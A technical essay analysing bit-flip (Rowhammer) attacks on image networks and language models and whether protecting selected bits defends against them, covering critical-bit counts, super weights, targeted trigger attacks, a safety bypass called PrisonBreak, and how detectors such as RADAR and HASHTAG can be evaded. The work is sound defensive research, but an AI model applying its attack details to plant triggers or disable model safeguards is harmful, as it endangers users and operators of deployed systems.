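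An attacker can also find substitutes for critical bits when a whole region of the model is unavailable. Many of Llama-3.1-8B's critical bits were in one matrix near the start of the model, which holds about 59 million weights. A second search that excluded this matrix found fewer critical bits, but it still found 18 that could each reduce accuracy to nearly zero. Most of them were in the corresponding matrix of the previous layer.

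The counts also depend heavily on the search method. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took the top 64 bits from each of five search methods and flipped them one at a time in three language models. The table shows how many of the 64 cut a model's MMLU accuracy by at least half.

| How the search chooses bits | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
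|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights in early layers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight size and gradients from one random input | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Unusually large signals inside the model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evolutionary search (AttentionBreaker) | 1 | 62 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 44 | 3 |

A complete defence of Mistral-7B would have to cover at least 62 single bits, but a defender who relied on the first method would have found only one of the damaging flips. Gemma-2-2B looks much more robust, although progressive bit search still found three damaging flips in it.

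The figures for Llama-2-7B are misleadingly low. The undamaged model scored only 47.1 per cent, so a damaged model that guessed at random would still keep more than half of that accuracy. Of the 64 bits found by the evolutionary search, 61 raised perplexity from about 8 to at least 1,000 when flipped. The researchers also flipped the same 64 bits in three models that combine Llama-2-7B with an image system. Every flip cut accuracy by at least half on open-ended questions, where guessing rarely helps. Llama-2-7B probably has about as many single critical bits as Mistral-7B under this test.

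### The storage format changes the count

Liu and Chen's experiments with random flips give another way to estimate the number of critical bits, one that does not depend on a search. They flipped every bit in a model's main weight matrices with a probability of 0.0003, and repeated this hundreds of times with different random choices. If N bits can each break the model alone, the chance that a trial misses all of them is

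(1 − 0.0003)ᴺ

OPT-125M, a small language model, failed in 26 of 500 trials (5.2 per cent), which gives an N of about 180. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4 per cent of 1,000 trials, which gives about 115. Llama-2-7B failed only once in 1,000 trials, which suggests an N of a handful. These estimates are rough because they assume that one decisive bit caused each failure. Liu and Chen confirmed this only in some representative cases, and each trial on the larger models also flipped millions of other bits.

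The estimate for Llama-2-7B is still hard to reconcile with the 61 harmful bits that Wang, Larson and colleagues found in the same model. If Liu and Chen's version had also contained 61 harmful bits, about 18 of their 1,000 trials should have failed.

The likely explanation is how each team stored the weights. Wang, Larson and colleagues used one step size for each whole matrix. One very large weight then makes the step size large for all the others, and flipping the sign bit of any weight in the matrix changes it by 128 of these large steps. Liu and Chen used a separate step size for each output of a matrix, so one large weight affects far fewer others. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is correct, a model's redundancy depends partly on its number format, and a defender could remove many critical bits by choosing a finer format.

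### Super weights and the steep case

Some language models depend heavily on individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single such weight, which they called a super weight, could make perplexity a thousand times worse and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing on tasks the model had not been trained for.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting the published super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, going from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. That model's score on a set of school science questions fell less, from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, probably because choosing among four answers is easier than writing sensible text.

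These experiments removed weights rather than flipping bits, but flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer can have almost the same effect as removing the weight. The largest weight in a group is stored as 127 steps, or 01111111. Flipping its sign bit gives 11111111, which is −1 step, so the weight is almost erased. If a super weight is the largest in its group, its sign bit is very likely a critical bit.

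Super weights also seem stable enough for a defender to find. Subramanian and colleagues passed 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in its internal signals. Nine weights did so for every sample, and the next most consistent did so for 63 per cent. Looking for large weights is less reliable. When the researchers chose weights by size in five other models, setting them to zero had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not every model has super weights, but the method may have failed to find them.

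Protecting a super weight whose loss would break the model may not be enough, because flips elsewhere can also do serious damage. Liu and Chen traced single-bit failures in OPT-125M to one internal signal, channel 706, which reached a value of about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A layer multiplies each signal by its weights, so an error in a weight attached to channel 706 has about 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight attached to a neighbouring channel. In the layer they examined, channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights, and a flip in the high bits of any of them gets the same amplification.

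This vulnerability is concentrated in a few channels but may be spread fairly evenly across the bits in those channels. Blocking the single worst bit on channel 706 would leave thousands of others that act on the same strong signal. Protecting all the weights on that channel would take about three kilobytes of storage per copy, and might remove far more of the attacker's options than blocking the same number of bits from a greedy list. Liu and Chen did not test this protection.

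### Does a targeted attack have fewer substitutes?

A targeted attack probably has fewer successful sets of bits to choose from. Most of the critical bits in these counts would be useless to it because they make the model fail at almost everything.

In the small digit classifier that Hong and colleagues examined, flipping one bit in any of 141 weights could make the network read a chosen 4 as a 6. A complete defence against that single error would have to protect a bit in each of those weights. An integer version of this floating-point network would probably have fewer such weights, but there could still be many.

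The attack on shopping agents evidently found a replacement set in all six language models. By the covering condition, this proves only that a complete defence needs at least two bits. The small falls in success rate resemble the early part of a flat ranking, but they could occur whether the attack has one good replacement or thousands. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to keep blocking each new set of flips until the targeted attack fails, and report how many flips it needs in each round.

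## Does protecting many more bits work?

Protecting thousands of bits has worked well against untargeted attacks on image classifiers. In one test, securing 24,000 bits meant that an attack that carefully searched for bits to flip did about as little damage as random flips. In another, protecting 1 per cent of the weights almost eliminated the accuracy loss in three of four networks. Both tests measured only accuracy, and no published test appears to have run a targeted attack against a protected set this large.

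### Securing everything the search finds

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) turned the repeated rounds of the *DeepHammer* test into a full defence. The defender runs the progressive bit search on a copy of the model until accuracy falls almost to the level of random guessing, then repeats the search, excluding the bits already found, until the list of bits to protect reaches its planned length. In the same paper, the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small undefended network, collapsed after 20 flips. At 20 bits a round, a list of 24,000 would take 1,200 rounds, or fewer if later rounds need more flips.

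To protect the listed bits from Rowhammer, the defence keeps moving the memory rows that contain them. Copying a row restores the charge that Rowhammer drains, so each move makes the attacker start again, even one who can follow the data to its new location. Zhou and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Copy a randomly chosen row into a spare row.
2. Copy the row with the critical weights into the random row's place.
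3. Copy the random row from the spare into the place the critical row has left.
4. Copy a row of less important weights into the spare, which restores that row's charge and prepares the next swap.

The researchers considered two attackers. The first doesn't know about the defence and tries to flip its usual short list of bits. The defender has secured all of these, so accuracy doesn't fall. The second knows about the defence, tries every secured bit without effect, and then searches for others to flip. The results count only the flips this second attacker makes outside the secured set, up to 100.

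On VGG-11, a classifier for the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, securing 8,000 bits instead of 2,000 forced the attacker to make about six times as many extra flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 bits secured, the extra flips did little more damage than random ones. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet also became harder to attack as more bits were secured, up to 151,000 in one and 311,000 in the other.

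This is the best evidence for selective protection, because the attacker knew about the defence and searched again for bits to flip. It is also consistent with the earlier failures, if many of the networks' bits are about equally useful to an attacker. The result applies to 100 extra flips chosen with the defender's search method, and is weaker evidence about larger flip budgets or other search methods.

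The paper also compares its defence with one that retrains the network with one-bit weights. The protected ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy of 91.71 per cent after 1,150 attempted flips, while the rival's accuracy had fallen to the level of random guessing by then. But the defender had secured exactly 1,150 vulnerable bits, so none of the attempted flips took effect, and the comparison doesn't show how the next few flips would have affected accuracy.

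### What share of the network was that?

Zhou and colleagues describe the 24,000 bits as about 4 per cent of the model, which cannot be right for a standard VGG-11. At that percentage, the whole network would have 600,000 bits, enough for only 75,000 weights at 8 bits each.

Three of VGG-11's convolutional layers have 3 × 3 filters, 512 inputs and 512 outputs, so each has 9 × 512 × 512, or 2.36 million, weights. All eight convolutional layers together have 9.2 million weights, or about 74 million bits, and the final layers that choose a class add more. The secured share was therefore at most about 0.03 per cent, less than a hundredth of the published figure. The mistake makes the defence look less efficient than it was.

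But the hardware would protect far more than those 24,000 bits, because it moves whole rows of memory. A row commonly holds about 8 kilobytes, so VGG-11 would fit in roughly 1,100 rows. If the 24,000 bits were spread evenly, each row would hold about 20 of them, and moving those rows would protect the entire network. Vulnerable bits tend to cluster, so fewer rows would probably need to move.

### Ranking weights by size

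Galil and colleagues choose what to protect without running an attack. Their defence uses the same ranking as their own attack, which favours the largest weights, and they justify it with a standard approximation. For a small change Δθ to one weight θ, the change in the network's loss R is roughly

ΔR ≈ g × Δθ + ½ × H × (Δθ)²

where g is the slope of the loss at that weight and H is its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the slope is close to zero, so the first term almost disappears. Flipping the sign turns θ into −θ, a change of −2θ. This gives

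ΔR ≈ ½ × H × (−2θ)² = 2θ²H

If the curvature is about the same for all the weights in a layer, the harm from flipping a weight's sign should be proportional to the square of its size. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 should then do 25 times as much harm as flipping that of a weight of 0.1. The defender can therefore find the important weights by sorting them by size, without data or gradients.

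The approximation is least accurate for the weights at the top of the list, because it assumes small changes and flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change. It also treats each weight separately, although flips interact. In the image network MobileNetV3-Large, two sign flips removed 81 per cent of the accuracy. Adding a third flip in the same filter as one of the first two reduced the accuracy loss to 47 per cent, while adding it in a different filter raised the loss to 94 per cent.

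The number format causes another problem. The derivation suits floating-point weights, which have a separate sign bit. In the two's complement code that most integer networks use, flipping the top bit moves every weight in a layer by the same 128 steps, whatever its size. The formula then becomes

ΔR ≈ ½ × H × (128Δ)²

where Δ is the layer's step size, and θ no longer appears. Sorting by size would still favour layers with large steps, since the largest weight sets the step, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one weight over another within a layer.

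In floating-point networks, protecting only the sign bits leaves the exponent bits exposed. Galil and colleagues found that flipping one chosen exponent bit in the first five blocks of layers reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero in three language models. The size ranking might still identify the right weights to protect, but the defender would have to protect their exponent bits as well as their sign bits.

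### How well did it work?

Galil and colleagues tested their ranking against the standard untargeted attack, progressive bit search, with a budget of ten flips. The table shows the accuracy reduction (AR) in per cent.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.87 | 39.08 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.87 | 58.83 | 0.00 |
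| ViT-B/16 | 82.30 | 40.51 | 0.21 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90 | 99.80 | 44.30 |

The text around these figures overstates them. It claims that protecting 1 per cent "nullifies the attack on every model we tried", but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44 per cent of its accuracy. At that loss, a network that normally classifies 72 per cent of images correctly would classify only about 40 per cent correctly. The text also claims that protecting 0.001 per cent halves the attack's effect on both ResNets, but on ResNet-18 it reduced the effect by only a third.

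It is also unclear what the numbers measure. The text describes them as averages over budgets of one to ten flips, but the table's label indicates that they are results at ten. The label seems more likely to be correct, because an average of 99.90 on MobileNet-V2 would mean that even one flip had ruined the network, and elsewhere in the paper the same attack needed three.

Even so, protection worked well for the other three networks. In ResNet-50, protecting just 250 weights more than halved the damage, and protecting 250,000 removed nearly all of it.

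MobileNet-V2 did much worse, and its small size doesn't fully explain why. It has about 3 million weights, so protecting 1 per cent covers only 30,000. Yet even with those 30,000 protected, it suffered slightly more damage than ResNet-50 did with 250 protected. Neither the number of protected weights nor their share of the network predicts the result across models.

The flip budget may explain part of the difference. In the paper's comparison of attacks, progressive bit search ruined MobileNet-V2 with three flips and ResNet-50 with five, but needed all ten to remove 91 per cent of ViT-B/16's accuracy. An attacker with ten flips could therefore succeed on MobileNet-V2 even with much weaker replacement bits, but would have no spare flips on ViT-B/16. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips to reduce ResNet-18 to guessing, more than this test allowed. The near-zero figures might rise if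 the attacker had 20 or 50 flips.

### Did the attacker search around the protected weights?

Galil and colleagues don't say whether the attack could look for other bits after they had protected some, which is the most important detail missing. An attack that only retries its original bits will fail if those bits are protected, no matter how many other bits in the network would work.

The result for ResNet-18 suggests that the attacker did not search again for harmful bits outside the blocked set. An AR of 0.00, rounded to two decimal places, means that the network lost less than 0.005 per cent of its accuracy. ResNet-18 classifies about 34,900 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly, so on the full set the attack would have reduced that number by fewer than two on average. This is consistent with an attacker who tried only blocked bits and so did no damage. An attacker free to choose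 the ten most harmful bits from the other 99 per cent of the weights would probably have done more.

This reading fits the authors' own view that the experiment is more significant as evidence that their ranking finds the weights progressive bit search attacks than as a test of a defence. If the attack did only retry its original bits, the table mainly measures how far the two lists overlap. That overlap is still useful to know, because it means a ranking that takes little compute can predict much of what a compute-heavy search will choose. But the test would then correspond to Zhou and colleagues' first attacker, who doesn't know about the defence and fails immediately.

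None of this is certain, because the results for MobileNet-V2 could have come from a renewed search or from original bits that the ranking missed. Repeating the experiment with an attacker who skips the protected weights would show which, and should take little compute for networks of this size.

### A test with random damage

A second experiment used random flips instead of an attack. In *No Data, No Optimization*, a preprint of the same work, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) selected 16 image networks that lost at least half their accuracy when 100,000 randomly chosen sign bits were flipped. These networks were unusually fragile, and for the smallest models in the study, 100,000 flips amounted to 8 per cent of the weights.

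The researchers then protected between 1 and 20 per cent of the sign bits, starting with the largest weights. Even the smaller sets reduced the damage substantially, while protecting a random 20 per cent barely helped.

Protecting 20 per cent of the bits at random should stop about 20,000 of the 100,000 flips, while protecting the largest 1 per cent should stop only about 1,000. If stopping those 1,000 helped more, most of the damage must have come from the large weights.

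Galil and colleagues argue that this test shows robustness to other attacks because it doesn't depend on their own way of scoring weights. But the test flips bits in the unprotected weights at random, while an attacker would look for the most harmful flips. The result is therefore better evidence that the defence would help against accidental memory errors than against other attacks.

The covering condition also explains why random protection works poorly against an attacker. If a defender protects a random 20 per cent of the bits, the probability that a given set of 13 flips contains no protected bit is 0.8¹³, or about 5 per cent. This would block most successful sets, but an attacker needs only one, and a network with thousands of successful sets would still have many left.

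### Comparing the protected shares

The tests protected very different shares of the model's bits. In the table below, the second-to-last column gives the number of protected bits per million bits in the model. The figures in the two rows from Galil and colleagues are based on 8-bit weights with only the sign bit protected. They would be eight times larger if the defender protected whole weights.

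| Test | Attack | Model | Protected | Bits per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Targeted | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 bits | 0.0016 | Success rate fell from 97.3% to 95.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | Untargeted | VGG-16 | About 120 bits | 0.1 | No noticeable weakening |
| Galil and colleagues | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 250 weights | 1.25 | AR fell from 93.87% to 39.08% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Untargeted | VGG-11 | 24,000 bits | About 330 | Close to random flips |
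| Galil and colleagues | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 250,000 weights | 1,250 | AR fell from 93.87% to 1.30% |

Protection improves down the table, which might suggest that the shopping-agent defence failed because it blocked too few bits. It blocked only 100, whereas 1 per cent of a model with 8 billion weights is 80 million weights, and even 0.001 per cent is 80,000.

But the rows differ in more than the amount of protection. The only targeted attack is also the only attack on language models, and it had the smallest protected share, so the effects of these three differences can't be separated. ResNet-50's good result with 250 protected weights may also depend on the attacker not searching again, whereas the attackers in the first two rows evidently did. A fair comparison would use the same model and attack and vary only the number of protected bits.

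### What would it cost?

On their project page, Galil and colleagues say that protecting the most vulnerable 0.1 to 1 per cent of weights causes no major loss of performance. In their paper, they don't report measurements of the overhead that spare copies or error-correcting codes would add.

Spare copies of the protected bits would take little storage. In a model with 8 billion weights, the sign bits of 1 per cent of them would fill 10 megabytes and two spare copies would fill 20, while the model itself takes up 8 gigabytes. Recording which weights are protected would take more space than the copies, because even a perfectly compressed list of an arbitrary 1 per cent of the weights needs about 80 megabytes. The list would also need protection, since flips in it could make the system check the wrong weights.

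Checking the copies could be the larger overhead. Most language models use all their weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A system that compared three copies every time would make 80 million comparisons per token, or 4 billion a second at 50 tokens a second. Specialised hardware might handle this easily, but the extra work may not be negligible.

Moving memory rows has a different cost. Zhou and colleagues report that their method needs no additional memory and only 0.02 per cent more chip area, but it does take time. Each swap lasts 270 nanoseconds, and the defence has to move every critical row before an attacker can access its neighbour often enough to flip a bit. If a memory bank (one of the sections that a chip can operate separately) has n critical rows, and an attacker would need time w to cause a flip, the paper's formulas imply that swapping takes up this fraction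 of the bank's time:

(270 ns × n) / (w + 270 ns × n)

The defence reaches its limit when moving all the critical rows takes as long as w. At that point, the bank would spend half its time moving data. For memory in which bits flip after 4,000 accesses to a neighbouring row, the limit is about 28,000 critical rows across 16 banks. It falls to 7,000 rows if 1,000 accesses are enough. Newer memory has tended to need fewer accesses, so this defence takes up more of a bank's time.

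The defence could easily move every row of a small image classifier. For VGG-11, this would take about 4 per cent of each bank's time, assuming 8-kilobyte rows and the 4,000-access figure. An 8-gigabyte language model would fill nearly a million rows, and the defence could move fewer than 3 per cent of them. Protecting 1 per cent of its weights would exceed that limit many times over if they were scattered evenly, because every row would hold about 80 of them and need to be moved.

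A defender might avoid this by storing the critical weights together. Eighty million 8-bit weights would fill only about 10,000 rows, and moving those would take roughly a quarter of each bank's time. But the software would have to fetch these weights separately and combine them with the rest of the model during every calculation, which would slow the model further. These are rough estimates from the paper's timings, and nobody appears to have built such a system for a language model.

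### Why targeted attacks may be different

Zhou and colleagues use "targeted" to describe the attacks they defend against, meaning attacks on selected bits. They search for flips that increase the network's ordinary error. Galil and colleagues also measure lost accuracy, and they distinguish attacks with this goal from *TFL*, which makes a language model give a chosen false answer.

The derivation behind the size ranking shows why the goal matters. It drops the slope term because training has already brought the network's own loss close to a minimum. A targeted attacker uses a different loss, which is low only when the trigger produces the chosen output, and training has done nothing to minimise it. For this loss, which can be called L, the slope term remains:

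ΔL ≈ −2θg + 2θ²H

Here g and H are the slope and curvature of L, the loss the attacker wants to lower. Flipping a small weight with a steep slope can lower L more than flipping a large weight with a shallow one. Suppose one weight is 1.0 with a slope of 0.01, and another is 0.2 with a slope of 0.5. Ignoring curvature, flipping the first lowers the loss by 0.02, and flipping the second lowers it by 0.2. A defender who ranked weights by size would protect the first, although the second is ten times as useful to the attacker.

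A stealthy attacker also has a reason to avoid the bits on these lists. Flipping bits in the largest early-layer weights disrupts the output for almost every input, which is why it works so well in an untargeted attack. A targeted attack's loss penalises changes to ordinary outputs, so its search would tend to reject many of those flips. It would also tend to reject many of the bits that Zhou and colleagues secured, because their search chose bits that damaged overall accuracy when flipped. A defender could therefore protect a million such bits and still leave exposed most of the bits a targeted attacker would prefer.

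There are also reasons for optimism. If a targeted attack has fewer successful sets of bits, a large protected set chosen with the right loss might stop it sooner than it would stop an untargeted attack. Some weights may matter for both kinds of attack, especially those that act on unusually strong signals inside a language model. Zhou and colleagues' method would also work with a targeted loss instead of the ordinary one, although defenders would have to repeat the search for each trigger and chosen output they wanted to guard against.

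*SANAI* (2026) spreads error-correcting information through a language model's weights. It reports perplexity with errors in up to 8 per cent of the bits and exam accuracy with errors in up to 6 per cent, but neither measure would show whether a hidden trigger still worked.

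## How much would a defender have to know about the attacker?

To predict which bits a targeted attack will flip, a defender would have to match at least eight of the attacker's choices. The defender can be sure of only one, the model's number format. Most of the others have too many possible values to try them all, and limited evidence suggests that a wrong guess can greatly change which bits the defender predicts.

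### The choices behind a list of bits

An attacker even has to choose how much each term in the loss counts. Wang and colleagues counted all the terms in their shopping-agent loss equally, but another attacker might give more importance to keeping ordinary behaviour unchanged. The defender in their blocking test knew all such settings. The table shows how well a real defender would do.

| Attacker's choice | Could a defender know it, guess it or cover every case? | Effect of a wrong guess |
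|---|---|---|
| Goal | Can guess the common ones, but attackers can invent others | A different loss, so possibly a different list from the first bit |
| Trigger | Can rarely guess it, because almost any word or pattern would do | Unmeasured |
| Desired output | Can sometimes guess it, such as a brand in a shop | The attack may use many bits that are not on the list |
| Sample data | Cannot know it, but can collect similar data | Possibly bits in other layers |
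| Loss weights | Can try a range of values | Little change in some models, a large one in others |
| Search method | Can run the published ones | The list may miss whole regions of the model |
| Flip budget | Can assume a large one | Harmless for a greedy search if the guess is too high |
| Number format | Knows it, if the defender runs the model | The list is useless, because the bits have different meanings |

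### Goals, triggers and chosen outputs

Bit-flip attacks on language models have many goals, and a defender who simulated only an ordinary attack on accuracy would be using the wrong loss for the three attacks below. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips make a model keep writing until its answers approach or reach a limit of 2,048 tokens, which wastes computing power. The attack in *SilentStriker* (2025) makes answers wrong but keeps them fluent, so users are less likely to notice the damage. The same paper describes PrisonBreak, which gets past a model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 flips.

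The attacker's chosen output matters even when the goal stays the same. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues made Qwen3-8B give false answers to two questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. Some answers were plausible, meaning the model already ranked their first word among its 20 most likely choices. The others were unrelated names.

| Question attacked | Plausible false answer | Flips | Unrelated false answer | Flips |
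|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US president | William Henry Harrison | 1 | Sakiko | 8 |
| Highest mountain | Mount Chimborazo | 3 | Mount Anon | 14 |
| Both together | Both of the above | 4 | Both of the above | 32 |

If a defender simulated the attack on both questions with the plausible answers and blocked the four bits it used, at least 28 of the 32 bits used in the attack with unrelated answers would remain available. That attack did more damage to the model, however, which solved 60 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems after the 32 flips, compared with 81 per cent after the four. This helps the defender somewhat, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to choose a plausible answer, and a defender can list some of those.

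Triggers are harder to cover. The search against shopping agents tries at least 400 flips in each of 50 rounds, or at least 20,000 in total. If each trial took one second, a search would last about five and a half hours. Running it for every combination of 1,000 trigger words and 100 brands would take one machine about 63 years. A defender could instead try a small sample of the combinations, which would work well if different triggers led to many of the same bits. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that overlap.

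In some attacks, the trigger does not exist until the attacker starts searching for bits to flip. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) optimises an image pattern and the choice of bits together, so that each suits the other. A defender cannot guess that trigger in advance and would have to run the same optimisation, which might not give a similar result.

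### Does the sample data change the list?

Gradient searches need example inputs, and the attacker's will differ from the defender's. The best evidence on whether this matters for a targeted attack comes from *Aegis*. Wang and colleagues ran a backdoor attack called ProFlip 100 times on the image classifier VGG-16, each time with a different random set of 256 images. ProFlip can change a weight in any layer, and the weight it selected as best was in different layers from run to run. *Aegis* doesn't report how often any particular weight or layer recurred, so the result shows that the list of critical weights can change, but not by how much.

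An attacker doesn't need the model's real training data. In *BDFA* (2021), the attacker generates artificial images from the network itself and uses them to compute the gradients. A defender can do the same, but can't know which artificial images the attacker generated.

Other experiments found that the choice of data has little effect on how well an attack works. *BitHydra*'s search used only four sample prompts on one model with 8 billion weights, and the resulting flips made the model's responses run to the length limit on all 100 test prompts. Galil and colleagues ran a version of their sign-flip attack with ten different random inputs on each of five image networks, and the accuracy reduction had a standard deviation of only 0.02. These results don't show whether the searches kept finding the same bits or found different bits that did equal damage. The second possibility would be much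 worse for a defender.

Guo and colleagues attacked two models to make them give false answers, both with and without weighting the search towards preserving other behaviour, and the weighting had very different effects in the two models. When they searched only the last layer of Qwen3-8B, both versions took four flips and left identical scores on three tests, so they almost certainly chose the same bits. When they searched the whole of a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the attack succeeded with nine flips with the weighting and failed after 50 without it. At least 41 of those 50 bits were not used in the successful attack.

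### Different searches, different bits

The greedy searches described so far choose one flip at a time. Bai and colleagues use integer optimisation, which chooses all the flips together. They treat each bit in part of the network as an unknown that must be 0 or 1, and look for the values that minimise

λ₁ × error on the attacked inputs + λ₂ × error on ordinary inputs

while changing no more than k bits. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each error counts. There are far too many combinations to try, so they convert this into an equivalent problem with continuous variables, which standard methods can handle.

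This method made an 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen image with an average of 7.37 flips, and succeeded every time. A version with a trigger used 3.4 flips and succeeded on 95.6 per cent of images containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 per cent in both cases.

A greedy search picks the same first 50 bits whether it will stop at 50 or at 100, so a defender can safely assume a large flip budget. Integer optimisation solves for a specific budget, and the best set of ten flips need not contain any of the best five. A defender would therefore have to repeat the search for each budget.

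A defender who tried to list the bits for every possible single-image attack would have to cover about 50 million cases for ImageNet's validation set alone, which has 50,000 images with 999 wrong classes each. But the single-image attack changes only weights in the network's final layer, which in ResNet-18 has 512,000 weights, about 4 per cent of the total. Protecting that whole layer would stop all 50 million versions without any knowledge of the image, the class or the budget. Attacks such as ProFlip, which can use other layers, would remain a threat.

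Even with the same algorithm, an attacker can choose to search only part of a model. In the DeepSeek model, Guo and colleagues needed seven flips when they searched only the last layer, nine when they searched everything, and 36 when they searched the last quarter of the model. The last quarter includes the last layer, so that search could also have found the seven-flip solution. It missed it because a greedy search commits to each flip without checking which flips could follow. The bits an attacker finds therefore depend partly on how the search happens to proceed, and a defender cannot work them out from the model alone.

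One search can also find critical bits in a model where another search with the same goal finds none. In a 32-bit version of the language model Qwen-1.8B, the older gradient search found no single bit that could ruin the model's performance on film reviews, while the search that Guo and colleagues introduced in *SBFA* found 71.

Two ways of ranking bits in image networks conflict in a similar way. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran the progressive bit search 100 times on each of two networks, with ten flips per run. The search mostly chose small weights. Of the 1,000 flips in each network, 844 in ResNet-20 and 936 in ResNet-18 hit weights within 32 steps of zero, on a scale that runs to about 128. Galil and colleagues' defence ranks the largest weights first, yet it protected three of four networks well against the same search.

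Number format may explain the conflict, because the reasoning behind the size ranking suits floating-point weights and Li and colleagues used 8-bit integers. The size ranking also compares weights across layers, while Li and colleagues measured each weight in its own layer's quantization steps. If a ranking works well in one format, that is weak evidence that it will predict an attacker's choices in another.

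None of these experiments directly measures how much the critical bits of different targeted attacks overlap. A simple test would be to block the bits found with one trigger, such as "sneakers", and then attack with another, such as "shirts". If the second attack needed no more flips than it would without the blocking, then blocking those bits would have given no protection against it. Researchers could also vary the output, data and algorithm one at a time.

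### Kerckhoffs's principle in reverse

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key, which its users can easily change. Security researchers now apply this principle to most defences, because attackers often learn how a system works.

*Aegis*, by Wang and colleagues, follows this approach. It assumes that the attacker knows the model and the defence's algorithm and settings, but cannot predict the random numbers that the defence generates while it runs.

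A defence that blocks a predicted list of bits works best when the defender knows everything about the attacker, and the attacker can weaken it by changing a setting. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that the attacker has the list of blocked bits and will search for others. Keeping the list secret would make an attacker waste some flips, but each failed flip would reveal a protected bit.

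### Defences built on an attack's habits

Some defences rely on a prediction of how the attacker generally behaves, rather than of which bits it will flip. The three below detect changes instead of preventing them, but they have the same problem if the attacker doesn't behave as predicted.

RADAR relies on the progressive bit search's preference for the top bit of an 8-bit weight. In the 100 runs on ResNet-20, Li and colleagues found that all 1,000 flips hit this bit. In ResNet-18, 913 did. Their system divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a total M, and stores two bits of that total. One of them is

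⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. Flipping a top bit changes M by exactly 128, so it always changes this stored bit. Flipping a low bit changes M by only a few steps and usually goes unnoticed. Two top-bit flips in opposite directions would cancel out, so the system uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. It also forms its groups from weights that are far apart.

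When a group fails the check, the system sets all its weights to zero. Most weights are already close to zero, which limits the damage. In ResNet-18, the system detected about 9.6 of every 10 flips from the progressive bit search. It raised accuracy from 0.18 per cent to between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on the group size, compared with 70 per cent before the attack. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who switched to the second-highest bit would need more flips. But they designed the system specifically for the progressive bit search, which they considered the strongest attack at the time.

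In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) try to predict which layers an attacker will choose. While the network runs, their system computes a hash of each selected layer, a short code calculated from its weights, and compares it with a stored copy. A change to one weight in a hashed layer is always detected, but changes to several weights escape detection about once in 256 times. They report detecting every attack by the progressive bit search, in some cases by hashing a single layer.

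They also write that their method applies to attacks with other goals, but this is true only if those attacks alter a hashed layer. Their threat model allows the attacker to know which layers the system checks, and such an attacker could flip bits in an unchecked layer. The researchers recognise that hashing every layer would cover attacks on any of them, but they hash only a few because the overhead rises with the number of layers.

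In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) try to control the attacker's choice of weights instead of predicting it. They add decoy weights that a gradient search is likely to select, and protect them with checksums. They report high detection rates and effective recovery with low overhead. The decoys don't influence an attacker who chooses targets without using gradients.

RADAR and HASHTAG both follow Kerckhoffs's principle in one respect, since an attacker who knows the algorithm still lacks a secret key or ordering. That secret makes it hard to alter the protected weights undetected, but it does not protect bits that the check leaves out. The designers chose what to check by studying one family of attacks.

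### CoarseHammer, an attack without a search

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, CoarseHammer, that follows none of these three patterns. It leaves the 8-bit weights alone and flips bits in the few numbers that a network keeps at higher precision.

In 8-bit language models, these are the small components that stay in floating point. In 8-bit image classifiers, they are usually the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results, stored as 32-bit integers. These numbers take up little space, and storing them in 8 bits would reduce accuracy. But if a 32-bit bias has step size s, flipping bit k changes it by

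s × 2ᵏ

Flipping a high bit can therefore move a bias by more than a billion steps, while flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can move it by at most 128. The steps for biases are finer, but a flip in a high bit can still overwhelm the layer's normal signals. In ResNet-18, a single random flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a random flip in the 8-bit weights.

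The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights, and uses no gradients or test data. In image networks, the attacker favours small groups of biases and groups that several operations share, but does not rank the bits within a group, because any flip there is useful.

The researchers first simulated an attacker who could flip any bit in these groups and chose bits at random. With a limit of 32 flips, the six image classifiers fell to the level of guessing in at least 89.8 per cent of runs. With a limit of 64, four language models did so in at least 81.5 per cent of runs. The median successful run took no more than 24 flips on any of the ten models. In four of the classifiers, it took two to four flips, while the progressive bit search, which carefully chooses which weight bits to flip, needed between 6 and 19.

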